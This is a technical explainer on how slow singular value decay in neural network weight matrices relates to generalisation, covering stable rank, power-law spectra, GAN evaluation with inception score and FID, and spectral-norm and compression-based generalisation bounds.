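# Slow singular value decay in neural network weight matrices and its effect on generalisation

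## Singular values, stable rank and what generalisation means

A neural network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weight matrix. This matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control*, proposed that the discriminator network of a GAN (a type of image generator explained below) does better on new data when these factors fall off slowly from the largest to the smallest than when a few large ones dwarf the rest.

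Researchers measure singular value decay in more than one way, and "generalises" means something rather different for a GAN than for a classifier.

### Stretching along directions

Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying an input x by W scales the component of x along each column of V by the corresponding singular value and places the result along the corresponding column of U. For example, a vector of length 1 along the third column of V comes out with length σ₃. If σ₃ is zero, no later layer can recover that component of the input from this output. In two dimensions, W turns the unit circle into an ellipse whose semi-axes have lengths σ₁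 and σ₂.

Two norms summarise the list. The spectral norm is σ₁, the most the matrix can stretch anything. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The stable rank is the ratio of their squares:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, describe the stable rank as a softer version of the ordinary rank, which is the number of singular values above zero. The stable rank never exceeds the rank, and equals it only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. It is also less sensitive to small disturbances. For example, a singular value that rises from 0 to 0.001 adds one to the rank but almost nothing to the stable rank.

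Consider three matrices with four singular values each.

| Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1 | 1.71 | 2.94 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

The first matrix passes on all four directions at full strength and the third passes on little besides one. Yet the largest singular value is the same in all three, so nobody could tell them apart from that number alone. This matters because a common GAN technique, spectral normalisation, works on exactly that number: it divides a weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Dividing every singular value by the same amount cannot alter their ratios, and Sanyal and colleagues accordingly note that the operation has no effect on the stable rank. (What happens to the spectrum over a whole training run with spectral normalisation switched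 on is a separate, empirical matter.)

The spectral norm is important because of its connection to the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a single matrix is its spectral norm. For a whole network, it is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, provided that the nonlinear functions between layers do not magnify distances, and the usual ones do not. Ten layers with spectral norm 1 can magnify a distance by a factor of at most 1, while ten layers with spectral norm 1.5 can magnify it by at most about 58. The true constant is often well below this bound because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

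The norms measure the size of a weight matrix and the stable rank measures its shape, so the norms can change while the stable rank stays the same. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network whose nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first weight matrix by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the network's function unchanged. Depending on b, the norms of either layer can be made as large as one likes, but the stable ranks do not change.

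Stable rank also hides some differences between spectra. In an example from Sanyal and colleagues, the spectra (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.71, 0.71) both have a stable rank of 2, but the first matrix removes one direction entirely, while the second keeps all three and shrinks two of them. Telling whether a network still carries weak features or has dropped them therefore requires looking at all the singular values.

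### The power-law exponent and the word "heavy-tailed"

Work on language models and large image classifiers often describes spectra by another number, the power-law exponent α. It belongs to heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built on observations of trained networks. The theory deals in the squared singular values λ = σ², which are the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, and asks how many of them lie near each size. According to Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, one form that it proposes for their density is

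ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above some chosen minimum.

A small α means a heavy tail. The density falls slowly as λ increases, so some eigenvalues are far larger than the typical one.

Decay in the sense of Jiang and colleagues concerns a sorted list, so α needs converting. The derivation holds for power laws of every kind, and *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) sets it out briefly. Integrating the density from λ upwards gives the share of eigenvalues larger than λ, which is proportional to λ^(−(α−1)). Now take the kth largest eigenvalue, λ_k. Exactly k eigenvalues are at least that large, counting itself, so k is proportional to λ_k^(−(α−1)). Solving for λ_k gives

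λ_k ∝ k^(−1/(α−1)).

*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) applies the same rule to a different matrix, the second derivatives of a network's training loss. For weight matrices one more step remains, because a singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue:

σ_k ∝ k^(−1/(2(α−1))).

The table illustrates this for a matrix whose hundred singular values follow the rule exactly. The singular values are given relative to the first.

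| α | Decay with rank k | 10th singular value | 100th singular value | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k^(−1/2) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 4 | k^(−1/6) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 31 |
| 6 | k^(−1/10) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 49 |

So "heavy-tailed" means fast decay by rank. The term is easy to read the opposite way, and the wording in some of the literature makes that mistake hard to avoid. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical treatment of the same approach, describes better models as having "more slowly-decaying" tails, but this refers to the density, which decays slowly as eigenvalues get larger. On the sorted list, the same matrix has a few very large values at the top, followed by a steep drop. At the other extreme, the spectrum is perfectly flat and α goes to infinity.

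When the terms are used consistently, the two lines of research seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues favour slow decay by rank, which goes with a large α. *HTMuon* (2026) reports the usual finding of the other line of research, that a smaller α often accompanies a better model.

Comparing α with stable rank requires caution. The fit covers only the eigenvalues above the chosen minimum, so α describes the top of the spectrum and not the small singular values, which may be most of them. The conversion above holds only for ranks inside the fitted range. Two matrices with the same α can therefore differ widely in stable rank. The fit may also be poor, since Mason-Williams and colleagues found that power laws typically describe the eigenvalues of real weight matrices badly. If that is right, an α of 3 roughly indicates how top-heavy a layer is but does not give exact decay rates.

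### Convolution kernels

Most image networks use convolutional layers, whose weights form a four-way array called the kernel rather than a matrix. For each pair of input and output channels, the kernel holds a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. Defining singular values for such a layer therefore requires choosing a matrix to represent it.

Jiang and colleagues reshape the kernel in the common way, giving each output channel one row that contains its weights for every input channel and grid position. A layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3-by-3 grids becomes a 128-by-576 matrix with 128 singular values. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) instead keeps whichever dimension is largest and merges the other three. It calls this procedure "to some degree arbitrary", though similar methods gave the same qualitative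 results.

The singular values of the reshaped matrix differ from those of the convolution, the operation that the layer performs on an image. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) worked out the relation in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. For a layer with m input and m output channels acting on n-by-n-pixel images, the reshaped kernel has m singular values and the convolution has mn². With 64 channels and 32-by-32 images, that is 64 against 65,536. They add that the largest singular value of the reshaped matrix is often quite different from that of the convolution, which bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant.

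A blurring filter shows the difference. Suppose it has one input channel, one output channel and a 3 by 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/9, so that each output pixel is the average of its neighbourhood. Reshaped into a matrix, this kernel is a single row of nine numbers, and its only singular value is 1/3. The convolution leaves an evenly grey image unchanged, so its largest singular value is 1. It also erases any stripe pattern that repeats every three pixels, so some of its singular values are 0. The convolution's singular values therefore decay from 1 to 0, although the reshaped matrix shows no decay.

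The true singular values can be computed in two lines of code. Sedghi and colleagues treat the image as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. They then apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to every grid in the kernel, which yields one m-by-m matrix for each of the n² spatial frequencies. The singular values of all these matrices together are the singular values of the convolution. However, methods that control the spectrum during training, including that of Jiang and colleagues, often work on the reshaped matrix instead, so a result about "the singular values of a convolutional layer" may apply only to that matrix.

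### Generalisation in a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples and then has to label new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on the training data and its error on new data from the same source. A network that mislabels 1 per cent of its training images and 6 per cent of new ones has a gap of 5 percentage points. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) states the standard notion that training generalises if training error and test error closely track each other.

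Test error is the sum of training error and the generalisation gap. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of roughly zero because it does equally badly on the training and test sets, so a small gap does not show that a classifier is good. If a method that flattens the spectrum lowers test error, it may have done so by narrowing the gap or by helping the network fit its training data. Theorems about generalisation mostly concern the gap, whereas experimenters mostly report test error.

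### GANs and mode collapse

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator receives both real and generated samples and learns to score real ones high and generated ones low. In the original version the discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training looks for

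min over G, max over D, of E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))],

where E stands for an average over real samples in the first term and over generated samples in the second. The discriminator's weights move to raise this quantity. The generator's weights move to lower it, using the gradient that comes back through the discriminator. The generator never has direct access to a real image, so the shape of the discriminator decides what it can learn, which is why so much work on spectra has gone into discriminators in particular.

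Mode collapse is a well-known failure of this arrangement, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample, each perhaps convincing, and loses the variety of the real data. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explain how this happens in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. The discriminator processes each sample separately, so nothing in its gradients pushes the generated samples to differ. When many of them are similar, their gradients point the same way and they all move towards the point that the discriminator currently scores as most realistic. The discriminator then learns that this point is fake and lowers its score. By then the samples are identical, so gradient descent cannot separate them and the whole cluster moves elsewhere.

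### What it means for a GAN to generalise

A generator does not predict labels, so the classifier's definition of generalisation does not carry over directly. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) notes that generative models have no generally accepted notion of overfitting. One definition in the literature stays close to the classifier's and compares the discriminator's output on training images with its output on held-out images. This difference describes the discriminator and does not show whether the generator is good.

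The theoretical work behind the slow-decay hypothesis defines generalisation differently, treating the true distribution of images as the target and the training set as only a sample from it. Arora and colleagues say that a GAN generalises, for a given measure of distance between distributions, if the distance between the generated and true distributions is close to the distance between finite samples of the two. Training can only make the distance between samples small, but if the GAN generalises, the distance between the distributions is then small as well. Jiang and colleagues bound the distance between the distributions directly, comparing the trained generator with the best one available.

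A generator that has memorised its training set shows why the distinction matters. It outputs only training images, so its distance to the training sample is practically zero. Arora and colleagues analyse this case for a high-dimensional Gaussian true distribution, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The memorising generator stays more than 1 away from the true distribution if the number of training examples grows only polynomially with the dimension.

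Whether a GAN generalises depends heavily on how the distance between distributions is measured. In a GAN, two distributions are far apart if some discriminator in the permitted class gives them very different average scores. Arora and colleagues prove that this "neural net distance" generalises from a moderate number of samples, because a class of networks with limited parameters contains a limited number of substantially different discriminators. They also show that the distance can be nearly zero when the two distributions are very far apart by stricter standards, since a limited discriminator may fail to detect missing variety. Restricting the discriminator, by its spectrum or otherwise, therefore makes generalisation easier to prove, but the proof then guarantees less about how similar the distributions are.

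### Inception score and FID

In practice, researchers grade GANs with two automatic scores and rarely measure the distance to the true distribution. Both scores rely on Inception, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photos.

Salimans and colleagues introduced the inception score. The classifier assigns each generated image x a set of label probabilities p(y|x), and averaging these over all the images gives p(y). The score is

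exp( E_x KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each image's label probabilities lie from the average. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many labels. Salimans and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judgement. How high a score can reasonably go depends on the data. Jiang and colleagues measured 11.24 for the real images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 26.08 for those of STL-10, a more difficult set on which every GAN they tested stayed below 10.

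Real images play no part in that formula, a drawback that Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, set out to remedy with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They feed real and generated images through the Inception network, record the activations in a late layer, and compute the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set. Treating both sets as Gaussian, they take the distance between the two:

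FID = ‖m − m_real‖² + Tr( C + C_real − 2(C·C_real)^(1/2) ).

A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur and black rectangles to photographs of faces, and the FID rose steadily as the damage increased, whereas the inception score fluctuated or stayed flat. They used the training images as the real images in the comparison.

Neither inception score nor FID measures a gap between training and held-out data. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, tested this by comparing a GAN with a memoriser, a "model" that only returns its training images. The memoriser had the better inception score, 11.3 to 6.49. It also had the better FID, as expected against the training images (0.51 to 38.6), but also against held-out test images (5.63 to 38.6), so changing the reference set does not fix the problem. The GAN did better on only one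 measure, which used a new neural network trained to separate a model's output from real images. When this network was tested on held-out images, the GAN scored 12.9 and the memoriser 14.7, where lower is better.

Gulrajani and colleagues trace this to sample size. If a score can be estimated accurately from m generated images, it can hardly distinguish a good generator from a fixed list of m² images drawn from that generator, because m random picks from the list will contain few if any repeats. A training set is also such a list, drawn from the true distribution, so a score can detect memorisation only if estimating it requires far more images than the training set contains.

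Later work found the same behaviour with other generators. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) compared FID on training and test images for models known to have memorised, and the comparison did not reveal the memorisation. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), FID for generated MRI scans improved as the share of copied training images increased. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) varied the size of the training set for diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. While the models were memorising, FID fell as the set grew. It rose to a local peak just after they stopped memorising, when the samples were new but blurred.

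None of this is evidence that ordinary GANs copy their training images. The GAN that Gulrajani and colleagues tested had an FID of 38.6 against both the training images and the test images, so it was far from reproducing either set. But an improvement in FID is hard to interpret. If a change to the discriminator's spectrum lowers the FID from 45 to 40, the generated images have become more like real ones in the features that Inception extracts. Steadier training or less mode collapse could produce that improvement without changing how well what is learned from the training sample carries over to the true distribution.

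## Norm-based generalisation bounds and what they say about decay

Inception score and FID cannot measure a generalisation gap, but norm-based bounds can limit it using a formula in the norms of the weight matrices. Two such bounds for classifiers, both from 2017, are larger under slow singular value decay if the spectral norms are fixed, but appear to be smaller if the Frobenius norms are fixed instead. The bound that Jiang and colleagues proved for GANs includes only a cap on the largest singular value of each layer, so it does not settle whether slow decay helps or harms generalisation.

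### Two margin bounds

Both classifier bounds use the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 7 for "cat" and its next-highest score is 4 for "dog", the margin is 3.

Take a ReLU network with L layers, none wider than d units, and n training examples. Let B be the length of the longest input vector and P the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is the upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every such network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

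test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·R / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R is what they call the spectral complexity:

R = P × ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ / σ₁(Wᵢ))^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ, and each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. (The full theorem subtracts a reference matrix from each Wᵢ first, for example its initial value. Setting the reference to zero gives the version above.)

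In the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, the stable ranks s₁, …, s_L appear openly. Apart from a small term in δ, the second part of the bound is a constant times

√( B² L² d ln(Ld) × P² × (s₁ + … + s_L) / (γ² n) ).

The bound grows with the product of the spectral norms multiplied by the square root of the sum of the stable ranks, and it shrinks as the margin or the sample grows.

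The proof shows where the two factors come from. Neyshabur and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to every weight and ask how much noise the network tolerates. Noise in one layer reaches the output only after the later layers have magnified it. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i, and its spectral norm is at most 1/L of that of Wᵢ, the output moves by at most

e·B·P × Σᵢ σ₁(Uᵢ)/σ₁(Wᵢ).

P determines how large the noise can be before some output moves by a quarter of the margin. A PAC-Bayesian theorem, which bounds the error of randomly perturbed predictors, adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance. That sum equals the sum of the weight matrices' squared Frobenius norms, and dividing each squared Frobenius norm by the same matrix's squared spectral norm gives its stable rank.

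The second bound follows from the first because the row lengths of a matrix with d rows add up to at most √d times its Frobenius norm, and a standard inequality replaces the sum of 2/3 powers with L times the square root of a sum of squares. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the Bartlett bound is strictly better than theirs. The two match when all units have incoming weight vectors of the same length. Otherwise the Bartlett bound depends on more than singular values. For example, if a 512-by-512 matrix has a single nonzero singular value of 1, its row lengths add up to 1 when all the weight is in one row and to √512, or about 22.6, when the weight is spread evenly across the rows.

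Experiments by Bartlett and colleagues support P, the product of spectral norms, more than the stable-rank factor that multiplies it. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were smaller, as expected. Replacing the row-length norm in R with other norms, including the Frobenius norm, made a negligible difference. The gap between test and training error also tracked P on its own quite closely over the course of training. The lower bound in the same paper shows that the complexity of such networks must grow with P, but it contains no other term from R. It therefore leaves open whether any valid bound must also grow with the stable ranks.

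### Fixed spectral norms or fixed Frobenius norms

If every layer has spectral norm 1, as spectral normalisation aims to ensure, then P is 1 and only the sum of stable ranks can vary. For seven layers of width 512 with flat spectra, the sum is 7 × 512 = 3,584. If instead the kth singular value of each layer is 1/k, each stable rank is about 1.64 and the sum is about 11.5. The first sum is about 312 times the second. The bound scales with the square root of the sum, so the slower decay makes it nearly 18 times larger.

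Neyshabur and colleagues drew much the same conclusion by comparing their bound with one that depends only on the size of the network and grows as √(L²d²/n). Even in the most favourable case, when B·P/γ is about 1, their bound is smaller only if the typical stable rank is well below d/L, which is about 73 for seven layers of width 512, ignoring constants and logarithms. For orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, using the norms gives no improvement over counting units and layers. Sanyal and colleagues later used the same reasoning to design a training method that lowers the stable rank while keeping the spectral norm fixed.

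Now suppose that every layer has the same squared Frobenius norm f and the same stable rank s. The definition of stable rank gives a squared spectral norm of f/s, so

P² × (s₁ + … + s_L) = (f/s)^L × L·s = L · f^L · s^(1−L).

The exponent of s is negative for any network with more than one layer. In a seven-layer network, doubling the stable rank of every layer while keeping its Frobenius norm fixed divides this quantity by 2⁶ = 64 and the bound by 8. The bound falls because a higher stable rank at fixed Frobenius norm means a smaller largest singular value in each layer, and these reductions multiply across layers, while the stable ranks only add.

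The two calculations give different results because the margin is held fixed in each when the spectrum changes, and it cannot stay fixed under both scalings. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer by a positive number c multiplies every output, and so every margin, by c. P is also multiplied by c, so P/γ does not change, and neither do the stable ranks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that a margin bound is valid only with this kind of normalisation, since otherwise anyone could improve it by scaling up the weights. The Neyshabur bound therefore ranks two trained networks the same way whether they are rescaled to have equal spectral norms or equal Frobenius norms.

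Doubling the stable rank of each of seven layers at a fixed Frobenius norm reduces P by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11.3. If the margin shrinks by the same factor, the eightfold improvement disappears.

| Fixed quantity | Margin | Effect of doubling every stable rank (seven layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms | Unchanged | Bound 1.4 times worse |
| Frobenius norms | Unchanged | Bound 8 times better |
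| Frobenius norms | Falls in proportion to P | Bound 1.4 times worse |

The margin's effect depends on which directions separate the classes. Suppose a network has seven linear layers, each with singular values 1/k, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. A signal along the first direction passes through at full strength, while a signal along the tenth shrinks to 0.1⁷, or one ten-millionth, of its original size. If the classes differ along the first direction, a flat network has no larger a margin than this one, and the full 18-fold penalty applies. If they differ only along the tenth, the flat network's margin is ten million times larger, and the penalty hardly matters. Real networks lie between these two cases, but their position cannot be determined from the stable ranks alone.

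A constraint on the spectrum also raises the first term of the bound, the share of training examples with a small margin, if it stops the network from fitting its training data. This happens regardless of how the constraint affects the second term. So neither calculation predicts test error without measuring the constrained network's margins.

### The GAN bound of Jiang and colleagues

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues concerns the distance between distributions in which a discriminator is the measuring instrument. The permitted discriminators are all networks with L layers, width at most d and a cap bᵢ on the spectral norm of each layer i. Let β be B times the product of the caps. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the true distribution and the trained generator's distribution is at most

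(smallest distance that any permitted generator reaches) + O( ρβ√( d²L log(√(dn)·Lβ) / n ) + ρβ√( log(1/δ) / n ) ) + ε.

Here ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the function, such as a logarithm, that the GAN objective applies to the discriminator's output, and ε is how far training fell short of the best fit to the sample.

The generator is fitted to the n training images, so it can do badly only if some discriminator's average score on those images differs from its average over the true distribution. The proof first shows that the excess distance is at most twice the largest such difference, plus ε. Replacing one training image changes this largest difference by at most 2ρβ/n, so it stays close to its average over possible training sets. That average is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the scores, which measures how well the discriminators can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the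 training images.

To bound this complexity, Jiang and colleagues ask how far the output moves when the weights move. They turn one discriminator D into another, D′, by swapping one layer at a time, a device known as telescoping. Each swap disturbs the signal by at most the spectral norm of Wᵢ − Wᵢ′ times the size of the signal, and the remaining layers magnify the disturbance by no more than their caps. Adding up the L swaps gives

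|D(x) − D′(x)| ≤ Σᵢ (β/bᵢ) · σ₁(Wᵢ − Wᵢ′).

Nearby weights thus give nearly the same scores, so a finite set of discriminators can approximate the whole class to within any chosen accuracy t. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number. For one d-by-d layer with cap b, it is at most (1 + √d·b/t)^(d²). Dividing the allowed error among the layers and multiplying their covering numbers gives a bound of (1 + √d·Lβ/t)^(d²L) for the discriminator. Dudley's integral, a standard formula, then sums the square root of the logarithm of the covering number over all accuracies. The logarithm turns the exponent d²L into a factor, and the square root turns that factor into the √(d²L) in the theorem.

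Since d²L is the number of weights in L square layers, the theorem's bound amounts to a parameter count multiplied by a limit on the Lipschitz constant. It depends on the singular values only through the caps bᵢ, so a discriminator whose singular values all equal 1 gets the same guarantee as one whose kth singular value is 1/k. The theorem therefore supports capping the spectral norm but gives no reason to prefer slow decay over fast.

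Even the case for capping is weaker than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They write that if every cap exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, so that β grows exponentially with depth, GANs cannot generalise from a polynomial number of samples. But their theorem only stops guaranteeing generalisation in that case, because a large upper bound does not show that the true error is large. Tightening the caps also makes the distance itself less demanding, as any restriction on the discriminators does.

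Jiang and colleagues recognise this second difficulty. They conjecture that the pattern of decay they observed under spectral normalisation helps to prevent mode collapse, but leave the theory to future work. When the slow-decay hypothesis was first published, it was therefore supported by a theorem about the spectral norm, experiments on the whole spectrum, and a conjecture connecting the two.

Their comparison with earlier theory is also inconsistent. They say that applying the method of Bartlett and colleagues directly would give a looser bound, but that bound grows as β√(d²L³/n) in the main text and as β√(dL³/n) in the appendix. The conference version, *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Networks under Spectrum Control* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), also has d²L³ in its main text. If dL³ is correct, the bound from Bartlett and colleagues' method would be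 tighter than their own, which has d²L, whenever d exceeds L², as is usual for wide networks.

The correct rate is d²L³. A d-by-d matrix with spectral norm 1 can have d rows of length 1, as the identity matrix does, so its row lengths can add up to d. If they do in each of L layers, the spectral complexity is (L·d^(2/3))^(3/2) = d·L^(3/2), which is the square root of d²L³. To obtain dL³, the row lengths would have to add up to no more than about √d. A layer with rows of equal length meets that condition only if its stable rank is near 1, and a cap on the spectral norm does not guarantee that. The combined bound at the end of the appendix, which takes the smaller of the two rates, relies on dL³ and so does not follow from the stated assumptions.

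With d²L³ in the Bartlett rate, the new bound is tighter by a factor of L, which is 7 for a seven-layer discriminator. This advantage holds for a class that caps only the spectral norms. If the class also required stable rank at most s and rows of equal length, the Bartlett rate would be √(dsL³/n), which is smaller than the new rate when s is below d/L². For seven layers of width 512, that threshold is about 10. Within this family of proofs, information about the rest of the spectrum therefore improves the guarantee when the singular values decay quickly.

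### Compression and noise sensitivity

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives a more intuitive argument for low stable rank. Suppose a trained network has millions of weights, but a much simpler network gives nearly the same outputs on the n training examples. If the simpler network has q parameters, each with r possible values, its test error exceeds the original's margin error on the training set by at most a constant times √(q log r / n). The guarantee is therefore stronger when the simpler network needs fewer parameters.

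A layer can be simplified by deleting its small singular values. Deleting those below t·σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest, changes the layer by at most t·σ₁ in spectral norm and leaves at most s/t² singular values, where s is the stable rank. A d-by-d matrix of rank r takes only 2dr numbers to store, because it is the product of a d-by-r and an r-by-d matrix. With t = 0.1 and width 512, a layer with singular values 1/k keeps ten of them and needs 10,240 numbers, while a layer with equal singular values keeps all 512 and needs 262,144. Arora and colleagues choose t small enough that the combined errors of all L layers stay within the margin, and recover the Neyshabur bound in a few lines. In their proof, the stable rank measures how many parameters a layer effectively uses.

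They considered the result far too pessimistic, since it assumes that every later layer magnifies the error as much as it possibly could. To improve on it they define noise sensitivity. Add Gaussian noise to an input x, scaled to the length of x, pass both through a matrix W, and compare the noise in the output with the signal. The average ratio of their squared lengths is exactly

‖W‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖².

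Since ‖Wx‖ is at most σ₁·‖x‖, this ratio is never below the stable rank. Noise spreads equally over all directions, so its average squared norm after multiplication by W is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values. A signal can concentrate on the directions that W stretches most, so a matrix with a few dominant singular values lets an aligned signal through and damps most of the noise.

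Low stable rank can make a layer robust to noise, but only for inputs that align well with its leading singular directions. A flat 512-by-512 layer has noise sensitivity 512 for every input. A layer of the same size with singular values 1/k has a sensitivity of 1.64 for an input along its first singular direction, 164 for one along its tenth, and more than 16,000 for one along its hundredth. From about the eighteenth direction on, it is more sensitive than the flat layer.

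Arora and colleagues therefore measure alignment on the data. Their "layer cushion" is the largest number μ such that ‖Wx‖ ≥ μ·‖W‖_F·‖x‖ for every input x the layer receives on the training set, so 1/μ² is the highest noise sensitivity on that set. Their main theorem replaces the product of spectral norms with the size of the network's outputs and with cushions, some for single layers and some for several layers together. The theorem covers only the compressed network, and they leave extending it to the original network for future work.

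Their measurements on VGG-19, a deep image classifier with 92.45 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, fit the argument. Training greatly increased the layer cushion, particularly in the later layers, which hold most of the weights. The theorem's effective parameter count for the twelfth layer was 22,735, about 1 per cent of the actual 2,359,296, but for the sixth layer it was nearly six times the actual number. An AlexNet that learned the true labels also had larger cushions than one that memorised random labels.

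The older bounds were too large on the same VGG-19 to guarantee anything for a dataset of 50,000 training images. The tightest, from Bartlett and colleagues, was about 10¹⁵ even without its depth and logarithmic factors, far more than a simple parameter count. At most, the older formulas might rank networks correctly, which the correlation studies discussed later examine.

### A bound that uses the whole spectrum

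Stable rank depends mainly on the largest singular values. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proved a bound with an adjustable measure of rank. For an exponent p between 0 and 2, their formula contains

S_p = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …) / σ₁^p,

whose numerator is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm. At p = 2 it is the stable rank. As p approaches 0 every nonzero singular value counts as 1, and S_p becomes the ordinary rank. A flat layer of width 512 has S_p = 512 for every p. A layer with singular values 1/k has 1.6 at p = 2, 6.8 at p = 1 and 512 at p = 0, because none of its singular values is exactly zero.

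The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold. Above the threshold lie few singular values, so that part has low rank and few parameters to count. Below it the singular values are small, and a norm-based argument deals with them. The best threshold balances the two costs. For L layers of width d, and leaving out logarithms and additive terms, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is

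(Lλ)^(p/(p+2)) × √(L/n) × √( Σᵢ (B·P)^(2p/(p+2)) × S_p(Wᵢ)^(2/(p+2)) × (2d)^(1+p/(p+2)) ),

where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which grows as the chosen margin shrinks. The theorem allows a separate p for each layer, and it holds for all values at once, so one can choose the best after training.

At p = 0 the exponents of P and λ vanish, and the bound reduces to a parameter count that accounts for rank. The number of examples needed grows as d·r·L² for layers of rank r, compared with d²·L² for full-rank layers. For width 512 and rank 10, this is a 51-fold reduction. Because rank does not depend on scale, a layer with fewer nonzero singular values has a better bound whichever norm is held fixed.

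Trained layers rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so a larger p often gives a tighter bound, which then depends on the norms again. With λ and B·P both equal to 1, the bound is tightest at about p = 1 for seven layers with singular values 1/k, and at p = 0 for the seven flat layers. At these values of p, the main term is about twice as large for the flat network. Slow decay therefore still gives a larger bound, but the difference is much smaller than the factor of 18 from the Neyshabur bound.

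For convolutional layers, the numerator of S_p uses the singular values of the reshaped kernel, and the denominator uses the spectral norm of the full convolution.

Ledent and colleagues were motivated by signs that training produces approximately low-rank weights. They cite a theorem about deep networks without nonlinearities, in which the layers multiply out to a single matrix A. Among all ways of writing A as a product of L layers, the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms is L times the sum of the singular values of A, each raised to the power 2/L. When L is large, this minimum is close to L times the rank of A. Weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights, therefore acts as a penalty on the rank of A. Keeping the Frobenius norms small in practice can thus favour fast singular value decay, because the network must still fit the data, even though flatter spectra appeared to be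 better in the fixed-Frobenius calculation.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should narrow the generalisation gap, so a bound that explains generalisation should shrink too. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that the Bartlett and Neyshabur bounds can instead grow as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. Each run stopped once 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so the margin was the same for every training set size n.

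Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts test error to less than a third but makes the bounds more than six times larger. The bounds still grew with n when evaluated at a larger margin.

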